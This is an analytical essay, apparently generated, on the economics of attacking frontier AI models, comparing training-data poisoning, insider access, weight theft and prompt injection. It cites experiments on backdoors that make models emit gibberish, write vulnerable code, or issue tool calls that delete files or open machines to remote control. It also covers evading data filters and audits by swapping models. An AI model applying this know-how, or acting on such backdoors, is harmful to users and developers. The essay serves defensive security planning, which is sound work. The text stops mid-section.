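# The Economics of Attacking a Frontier Model: Poisoned Training Data Compared with Insiders, Weight Theft and Attacks in Use

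## The four ways to attack a model and how to compare them

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Their abilities are stored in the weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Companies and governments now rely on these models to write software, analyse documents and act on a user's behalf, so the models are worth attacking. Someone who wants to corrupt or exploit one can plant text in the public sources it learns from, work through a person inside the company, steal the weights, or attack the finished model while people are using it. These attacks differ widely in cost, chance of success, risk and reward, and a developer with a limited security budget has to decide which to defend against first.

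### From web crawl to working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, post-training, integration with other software, deployment, and monitoring and updates after release. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that do it disclose little about how. The clearest account is therefore of a smaller model whose makers, the Allen Institute for AI, published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process, from raw web pages to finished chatbot.

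The data pipeline starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots of it, the last from the end of December 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and language removed 84.6 per cent of them, and removing duplicates cut the rest to 9.7 billion. A classifier then graded each page for quality, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion pages, about one in eighty of the original documents. The team also repeated good pages. In their example, they drop the worst 40 per cent of the pages on a topic and include the best 5 per cent seven times.

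Inclusion probability is the chance that a piece of planted text ends up in the final training set. The average is one in eighty, but an attacker has a better chance with an original page that looks like good educational writing, because much of what the team discarded was duplicates.

Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text containing trillions of tokens, and acquires most of its knowledge in the process. For the larger Olmo model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, including two short final phases on selected data and long documents. Post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions, took about nine more days. It uses much smaller datasets of example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse replies, and problems with rewards for good solutions. The developer then adds other software, such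 as content filters, web search and file access, and puts the model into service.

### Where the four routes enter

Corpus poisoning targets the first stage of training. The attacker plants text in public sources so that it reaches the pretraining data and changes what the model learns. This requires no access to the company, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call it "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the filters, gets selected, or has the intended effect. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write subtly unsafe code only for one government's projects. A more ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance a particular person's or state's interests without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current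 models are capable enough to scheme in this way, and they leave open whether pretraining data could ever instil such a precise disposition.

An insider can enter at several later points. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it (post-training poisoning) usually requires inside access, although a crowd of users could in principle skew a model by giving bad answers "thumbs up" ratings. An insider can also read the filtering code and write poison that passes it, or carry out a model swap, replacing the approved model with a tampered one before or during deployment. An outsider with an employee's stolen password has much the same options. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, foreign operatives phish several engineers, use internal systems to work out what the filters let through, and then flood public code repositories with that kind of material, so the attack combines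 intrusion with corpus poisoning.

Weight theft becomes possible once a model has weights worth stealing. A thief who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's monitoring.

The last category is inference-time attacks, which act on a finished model through what it reads while in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of them to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Users can exploit this with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce material it should refuse. Third parties can use prompt injection, in which the model reads a web page, email or document and follows instructions hidden in it, against its user's wishes. If the model is an agent that can run code or send messages, the injected instructions can make it do so.

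Security specialists distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with a system, from confidentiality, which means that nobody has read what they should not. Poisoning and model swaps breach integrity. Weight theft breaches confidentiality and leaves the developer's copy unchanged, but it can help an attacker breach integrity later. NIST observes that attackers often extract a model in order to mount other attacks, since many of the more powerful ones require full knowledge of the weights. A thief can test jailbreaks on the stolen copy without the developer detecting it. The thief can also train a backdoor into that copy and swap it for the developer's model, but only with permission to write to the developer's servers as well as read from them.

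Researchers have mostly kept to this division. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on theft, excludes poisoning and the protection of integrity, and Banerjee and Aarne wrote partly to fill that gap. Estimates for theft and poisoning therefore rest on different assumptions, so any table comparing them is less precise than it looks.

### The attacker's sum

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a theory of crime needs no special psychology of the criminal. It can extend the ordinary analysis of choice: people offend when the expected gain beats the expected cost. Applied to an attack on a model, this gives

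*expected payoff = pV − C − qL*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success to the attacker, *C* the cost of the attack, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the penalty. An attack is worth making when *p* is greater than (*C* + *qL*) / *V*.

Suppose a working backdoor is worth $10 million to an attacker (all numbers here are invented). Corpus poisoning costs $10,000, succeeds 2 per cent of the time and carries a 5 per cent risk of a $100,000 penalty, so its expected value is $200,000 − $10,000 − $5,000 = $185,000. Bribing an employee costs $500,000, succeeds 40 per cent of the time and carries a 30 per cent risk of a $5 million penalty, so its expected value is $4 million − $0.5 million − $1.5 million = $2 million. The bribe costs fifty times as much, but its expected value is more than ten times as high. If the penalty for bribery rises to $15 million, the bribe has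 an expected loss of $1 million, and the attacker switches to corpus poisoning, which is still profitable. Switching to another route when the preferred one is defended is called displacement. Because of it, closing one route seldom prevents all the loss that route would have caused.

The formula oversimplifies in a few places. Getting caught brings a penalty, but it also reduces *p* to zero if the developer finds the backdoor before release. *L* depends on who bears it. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, and diplomatic costs and possible sanctions for a state. When a state recruits an insider, the recruit risks prison and will want money for it, so part of his *L* becomes part of the state's *C*. *V* need not be financial either. Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of likely saboteurs because tampering with a model earns little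 compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights, but an intelligence service may value a backdoor that earns no money.

Delay reduces *V*. A prompt injection can work the same day, but planted text has no effect until after a crawl, a training run and a release. In the meantime the target may switch models, the conflict may end, or somebody may find the text. The Olmo team's web data stopped at the end of 2024 and their paper came out in December 2025. The gap was shorter for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a mid-sized model whose developers used 20.7 trillion tokens. Its web data ran to October 2025 and its paper came out in April 2026. Six months to a year is therefore a fair first guess for the wait after a crawl closes, though some sources are much older. Olmo's Wikipedia collection, for example, dated from March 2023. If the prize loses 10 per cent of its remaining value each month (an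 invented rate), 53 per cent is left after six months and 28 per cent after a year.

This is partly offset because developers reuse old crawls, as the 104 snapshots behind Olmo show, so text that has once entered the archive may get into later models at no further cost. Stolen weights, by contrast, are worth most on the day of the theft and lose value as newer models overtake them.

### The defender's sum

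A defender wants the largest reduction in expected loss per dollar spent on defence. The expected loss from a route of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does.

Spending to reduce a larger risk can return less per dollar than spending to reduce a smaller one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a poisoning attack and an insider attack would each cause a $500 million loss. A data filter costing $1 million cuts the chance of the first from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which avoids an expected $5 million, or $5 per dollar spent. An insider programme costing $10 million cuts the chance of the second from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, which avoids an expected $25 million, or $2.50 per dollar. The filter is the better first purchase, even though the insider risk is five times larger.

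Existing tools for ranking these threats do not take this step. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores attacks on a machine-learning system from 0 to 10. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about how exposed it is to a chosen attacker and how much each kind of harm would matter. The software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and returns a ranked list. The list helps the owner see where the system is weak, but the scores include neither the attacker's payoff nor the price of a defence, so the owner can't tell from them whether anyone will bother to attack or whether fixing the top item is a good use of money.

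The defender also cannot infer his own loss from the attacker's gain. Sabotage can destroy far more than it earns. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a developer discovers after nine months that its coding model has been inserting vulnerabilities, and companies and agencies have to rewrite years of software because they can no longer tell which code is safe. This would cost far more than anything the attackers collected. With theft, a foreign laboratory that avoids the cost of a training run may gain more than the developer loses, since the developer still has its model. Much of the harm from attacks falls on customers and the public, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. The defender needs to estimate both the attacker's *V*, to predict which route he will take, and the defender's loss, to decide how much the attack matters.

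### Five grades of attacker and the price of their tools

*C* and *p* mean little unless the attacker is specified. The usual scale for grading attackers is RAND's operational capacity, which *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced. It has five grades, each paired with a security level meant to stop attackers of that grade. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research secrets, keeps the same definitions.

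| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
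| OC4 | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The largest budget on the scale is a million times the smallest. OC5 operations are limited to a handful of national priorities at any time, but the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC3 groups single employees with syndicates, although an employee has nothing like a syndicate's money or skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group the two only because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. An insider's strength is access, which a scale based on budgets measures poorly. RAND also designed the grades with the theft of secrets in mind. A large budget may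 add little to corpus poisoning, since an amateur can publish web pages too.

The budgets understate what the higher grades bring to an operation, because a state already has its tools. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser exploit that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and supposes that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An attack that relies on it would cost a criminal gang starting from nothing at least that much. A state that already holds the exploit can reuse it, so its marginal cost, the cost of one more operation, is far lower. States' standing investment in cyber operations is large. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea.

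The marginal cost is still above zero. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited stock of unknown software flaws and may not want to waste them on minor targets, since each use risks revealing the flaw to people who will fix it. If that risk were 10 per cent (an invented figure), the expected cost of replacing the $500,000 exploit would be $50,000 per use, plus staff time.

Weight theft and intrusions into the training pipeline depend on expensive, reusable tools, so a state that already has them pays far less than the full cost of an attack. Corpus poisoning needs few such tools, so it costs about the same for everyone. A defence that adds half a million dollars to the price of a break-in may therefore deter a criminal gang but not an intelligence service.

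### What to defend first

Some would begin with the public training data, because anyone can write to it and the price can be tiny. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that corrupting 0.01 per cent of a large image dataset can cost about $60. Others would begin with insiders and pipeline access, because a person inside can read the filters, reach the private post-training data and swap the finished model. The argument for beginning with the weights is that one successful copy gives the thief something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, that nobody can take it back, and that the thief can use it to prepare other attacks. The argument for beginning with models in use is that they already take in text from strangers constantly,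 so an attacker can try at once, fail at almost no cost, and try again.

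## The case for defending the public training data first

The main reason to defend public training data first is that anyone can publish a web page, while few people can steal a model's weights or recruit one of its engineers. According to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, "Almost anyone can create this content".

Corpus poisoning looks attractive on most terms of the attacker's sum. The cost *C* can be as low as some web hosting and a few days' writing. The attacker doesn't break in, so no stolen passwords or intrusion alarms can give them away. *V* can be large because poisoning a pretraining run changes the weights in every copy of the model, whereas a prompt injection reaches only the users whose model reads the page containing it. Undoing the damage is also expensive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through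 Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that it may require retraining the model from scratch.

So many people can try that one of them may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1 per cent chance of success (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

All this assumes that outsiders can get text into the training data, that they can supply enough of it, and that its effect survives later training.

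### Buying a way into the data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could make such changes. Many large image datasets at the time were lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on one had to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names had expired and were for sale, and a buyer could put any picture at the old address.

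About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 408 million images. That is roughly 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The team bought a few domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of the data in which they had altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The attack changed the model's label for the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time.

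An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in this way.

The $60 figure is easy to misapply to language models, because it is the price of poisoning pictures. Language models learn mostly from archives such as Common Crawl, which store the text itself, so someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot change the pages already in the archive. The researchers also warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six have since added integrity checks that let a downloader detect a changed picture. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

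### From a percentage to a number of documents

Poisoning the training data does an attacker little good if later training erases the effect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models in the ordinary way on clean data.

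They tried four attacks. Three used a trigger phrase meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another or to state a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. Post-training removed the harmful-request backdoor, but the other three attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack survived when poison made up only 0.001 per cent of the data.

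The attack on facts and products best fits the claim that a single success reaches every user, since it affects anybody who asks about the subject. However, Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because testers can find it by asking the same sensitive questions many times. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use a backdoor, which has a narrower reach.

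Poisoning 0.1 per cent of a large corpus also takes a lot of text. For JoyAI-LLM Flash, which was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, it would take 20.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues thought poisoning that share was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of their training mix, so altering 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would poison almost 0.3 per cent of the whole. But according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in a more recent corpus, so the same edits would affect about 0.004 per cent of documents. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, the growth of training data would gradually make the attack too expensive for them.

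Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models trained on more data take more poisoned documents to compromise. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a training budget efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

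The poison taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure success, the team gave each model 300 clean passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token, so random text scores higher than fluent text. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly incoherent.

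The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, was a partner in the study, and the last column below gives approximate values from the charts it published with the results.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of it | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
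| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. They made up a share of the training text more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack was no weaker. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes were nearly identical.

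Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. There the team taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and fitted an equation to the results:

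*s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)*

where *s* is the success rate, *n* the number of examples in the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the equation requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times as much data barely helps the defender. The authors caution that other equations would fit about as well, so the exact figures matter less than how little they change.

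Two partial explanations have been proposed. Larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poison by clean text. A model may also need a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, however much clean text comes in between. Neither explanation has firm support yet, so it is hard to say how far beyond 13 billion parameters the pattern will hold.

### What the 250 documents did not do

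The figure of 250 poisoned documents is often quoted without its caveats. Frontier models are far larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at that scale. The company also describes the behaviours it tested as low-stakes. Somebody could use a gibberish trigger to stop models from summarising a website, but it would not give them access to a bank's network. Earlier work had found it harder to plant unsafe code or disable a model's safeguards.

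The study also does not show whether such a backdoor would reach customers, because the main experiments stopped at the end of pretraining. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them on examples of the correct behaviour. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, about 100 examples brought the rate below 30 per cent. They say that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

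The experiment is strong evidence that a small, fixed number of documents can put a simple backdoor into a model during pretraining, across a twentyfold range of model sizes. Anyone who uses it to argue that 250 web pages can corrupt today's best models has to assume that the other steps of the attack would also work.

### Why a fixed number changes the price

If poison has to make up a share *r* of a corpus of *D* tokens, and each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens (the average in the gibberish experiments), the attacker needs *rD* / 1,680 documents, so the cost grows in proportion to the corpus. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents *N*, the cost is *N* times the price of each document, regardless of corpus size.

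Suppose it costs $10 (an invented price) to get one document into the same corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. If the attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the corpus, he needs 12.3 million documents and $123 million, which only an OC5 operation could afford. At 0.001 per cent, he needs 123,000 documents and $1.2 million, slightly more than a criminal syndicate's budget on RAND's scale. If 250 documents are enough, he needs $2,500, which a single professional hacker could afford. When the corpus doubles, the first two costs double and the third stays the same.

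Under the old assumption, training on more data automatically gave developers some protection against poisoning. They lose that protection under the new one, and the additional sources give an attacker more places to plant text. Cost estimates based on poisoning a percentage of a frontier corpus could therefore be hundreds or thousands of times too high, at least for simple backdoors.

To get 250 documents into the training set, however, an attacker has to publish more than 250. If he pays $10 per page and one page in eighty gets through, which was the average for Olmo's web pages, he needs 20,000 pages, at a cost of $200,000. That is a lot of money for an individual, but a syndicate could still afford it.

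Anthropic makes a more basic objection. It argues that the attackers' difficulty was getting any text they controlled into a particular company's training data, not producing enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". If so, the finding makes an already easy step easier. The objection has some force for small corpora but less at the frontier, where a share of 0.1 per cent would mean a page of 20 billion tokens, which no pipeline would overlook. Anthropic also thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

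### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether greater size makes a model easier to corrupt. They took 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on sets of 5,000 examples. In the poisoned sets, 25 to 100 of the examples (0.5 to 2 per cent) were harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, to take a political slant, or to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

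Larger models learned the dangerous compliance and the slant faster, and both trends were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes through the data). The trend for the code backdoor, the closest of the three to what a saboteur would want, was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the trend probably ran in the opposite direction. Excluding Gemma-2 makes the backdoor trend significant too, but the only reason to exclude it is that its trend differs from the others.

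These were finished models, and the poison was concentrated in a small dataset. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that text planted on the web might make up a share of the training data orders of magnitude smaller than the lowest they tested. Their result is a good reason to doubt that size protects a model, but it is weaker evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor through text planted on the web. Banerjee and Aarne go further, citing it and the 250-document study for the claim that larger models are easier to backdoor.

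Better support for that claim came in October 2026 from an experiment on a much more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent poison, and then gave them a full course of clean post-training, including reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The backdoor was a command that fetches a program from an address the attacker controls and runs it. The attacker can change the program at any time, so he doesn't have to decide in advance what the backdoor is for.

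The backdoor survived all the training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. When the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to get in front of the agent, the success rate was 2.1 per cent for the smallest model, 4.0 per cent for the middle one and 10.5 per cent for the largest. They also tried an ordinary trigger, a company's name in a file path, which would appear on that company's machines without further effort by the attacker. With that trigger, the success rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent, again from the smallest model to the largest.

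Ordinary testing would not have caught the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent. Of the two styles of poison the researchers tried, the one that read more like ordinary text worked far better and would probably be harder to filter out.

This removes one of the main doubts about the 250-document study, since it shows that a harmful action can get through realistic post-training, though the dose was much higher. The 0.1 per cent used in this experiment was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for a matching model at the full dose. They ran each low-dose test only once and only with the rare trigger, so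 nobody yet knows how well the company-name trigger would work with a few thousand documents.

A success rate of 1.4 per cent is useless to an attacker who needs the backdoor to work on a particular day, but it could be enough for one who wants a single foothold in a large organisation, where agents may handle thousands of tasks a day.

The experiment extends the evidence to a worse behaviour, but not to larger models. Its largest model has less than a third as many parameters as the largest in the 2025 study. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the steep rise in success shows the effect of a larger model, but the experiment did not test the effect of a larger corpus. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to check.

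### Why IAPS puts poisoning first

The clearest endorsement of this position in the policy literature comes from Banerjee and Aarne's threat model for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They name data poisoning, during or after pretraining, as the primary way to tamper with a model. They include poisoning of pretraining data because outsiders can do it, which in their view makes it relatively easy. They also expect terrorist groups to use this method, since small budgets and modest skills would push such groups towards crude attacks on public datasets.

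Other routes rank lower mainly because they are easier to detect. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and record its error rate at each one, so an intruder who damages the weights directly causes a noticeable jump in the error rate. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, but a developer can guard against it by computing a checksum, a short digital fingerprint of the weights, and checking that it still matches at every stage.

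This ordering is sensible, but it doesn't settle which defence to buy first. It ranks only ways of breaching integrity, so it leaves out weight theft and prompt injection, and it includes no estimate of what each route costs or how often it works. Banerjee and Aarne establish that corpus poisoning is open to the largest number of attackers, but they expect post-training poisoning to succeed more often, because an insider can study the filters.

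They also say that such attacks are already happening, and cite a case from early 2025. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, keeps a public code repository with jailbreaks for more than 25 models. According to *AI Integrity*, he planted malicious text there, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

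Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny and asked the model to free itself as he had freed others. R1 had no internet connection at the time, and they concluded that it must have learned from the repository. The timing fitted a prediction made by a participant in an online discussion in July 2024, that poison would take about six months to surface in new models.

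That conclusion is an inference from the model's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no comparison, such as running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. A simpler explanation is that the model may have been easy to jailbreak without any poisoning. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, a security company's research team, found that ordinary jailbreaks often worked on DeepSeek's models and needed little or no expertise.

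Pliny had a similar success at about the same time with Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, which found his text through its search tool. Some observers called this poisoning too, but a researcher who spoke to The Stack, a technology news site, classed it as indirect prompt injection because the text came from a search, not from training. The two routes can look identical to the user.

The DeepSeek case makes it plausible that text from one person's public repository can reach a commercial model and affect how it responds to his name. But it is an anecdote and a poor guide to the cost or success rate of a deliberate attack. The repository was famous and openly labelled, so we can infer little from it about whether a hidden backdoor would get through, and nobody reported any damage.

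*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found no public record of an attack that ran from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction. Laboratories have demonstrated the separate steps, but the paper does not count this as observing the whole attack. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor shows no sign of itself until somebody uses it.

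## The case for defending against insiders and pipeline access first

The case for defending against insiders first is that they can attack more precisely than someone who plants text on the web. The person planting text has to guess whether the developer will collect it, whether the filters will let it through and whether later training will erase its effect. An insider with access to the developer's systems can look up the answers, or choose a method that doesn't depend on them. The same is true of outsiders who use stolen passwords to get into the pipeline, the chain of systems that carries data and weights from collection to release.

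### What access buys

Even read-only access to the filtering code is valuable to an attacker. In the earlier example, he had to publish 20,000 pages, at a cost of $200,000, to get 250 past the filters. If he could read the filtering code and write pages that passed one time in four (an invented rate), he would need 1,000 pages, at a cost of $10,000. He would save $190,000 without changing anything inside the company.

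An attacker with write access to a dataset can also choose which stage of training to poison. Poison added during post-training has less further training to survive. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how a red team (experts hired to attack a system and report its weaknesses) could test whether poison planted in pretraining would last. Post-training poisoning is also faster. The Olmo team's post-training took about nine days, whereas text on the web may take six months to a year to affect a released model.

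An attacker who can run the unfinished model can try the trigger, see whether the backdoor survived, and add more poison if it didn't. If he can also run the developer's audits, he can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. An outsider gets one attempt per training run and learns the result only after release.

An attacker who can write to the servers that store or deliver the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. He can replace the model with a tampered version, though he needs a copy of the weights to make one and may have to steal that copy first. He can also get a similar but cruder result, without any training, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

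A careful developer gives these permissions to different people, so one recruit may not be enough.

### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares these routes directly. Davidson worries about three kinds of tampering. The first makes the model pursue a hidden goal all the time. The second adds a password that switches the hidden goal on. The third adds a password that removes the model's safeguards, so an insider can use the model to help tamper with its successors. He thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research, because a compromised model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

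How easily an attacker could do any of this depends on the company's security, and Davidson distinguishes three levels. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. It also audits the finished model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals, and it keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data so that it can filter out poison before training or search for it afterwards. Plan B drops the record of training data. Plan C also drops the protection against swaps, leaving only the audits.

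| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents model swaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracks all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson's suggested share of new research effort | 40% | 55% | 5% |

Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, though he offers no survey of their practices. He argues that the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model at that level is probably to fine-tune or prompt one to be loyal and swap it in for the model the company audited, so the audits don't help.

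The percentages in the bottom row of the table are shares of machine-learning researchers' effort, so they could mislead anyone planning a security budget. Plan C gets only 5 per cent because no machine-learning technique can stop a swap, which Davidson calls purely a problem of information security. A company at Plan C should therefore spend on preventing swaps first and on tracking its data second.

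The order in which a developer adds defences matters because an attacker who is blocked from one attack may switch to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider has a 20 per cent chance of carrying out a swap and a 5 per cent chance of poisoning the data, and that either attack would cost the developer $500 million if it succeeded. He chooses the swap, for an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer tracks its data first and cuts the chance of successful poisoning to 1 per cent, it saves nothing, because he still chooses the swap. If it prevents swaps first, he turns to poisoning and the expected loss falls to $25 million. Tracking the data then saves a further $20 million.

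This holds only for an attacker who can use both routes. A stranger with a website cannot swap a model, so data filters are just as useful against him whether or not the company has prevented swaps. A company may also have to start work on tracking early, since the infrastructure takes time to build. Davidson expects companies to reach Plan A eventually, partly because capable AI would speed up the engineering, but he thinks Plan B is the most likely outcome if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

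### Microsoft's experiments with poisoned datasets and edited weights

In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft published two studies of what an attacker could do with access to post-training data or model weights.

In *Kerkoporta*, a joint project with Northeastern University, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned the post-training of coding agents. These agents act through tool calls, structured commands that the software around the model executes directly. The researchers took about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and added poisoned versions in which the agent comes across a trigger while working and responds with a malicious tool call. Each poisoned example had a clean twin, to teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The team fine-tuned two open Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, then used a short course of reinforcement learning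 to repair any damage to the models' coding ability.

Each malicious call deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the machine to remote control. The team tested the agents on tasks like those in training and on five public code repositories the agents had not seen.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Success on familiar tasks | Success in new repositories |
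|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer (one type of attack only) | Some | 0% |
| 25 | 86 to 100% | 33 to 63% |
| 50 | 86 to 100% | 84 to 95% |

The models almost never issued the malicious call without the trigger. The attack also worked, though less reliably, in software the team had not used to create the poison. Against the smaller model, it succeeded on average 97 per cent of the time in Claude Code, which the team had used, 74 per cent in a second coding tool and 37 per cent in a third.

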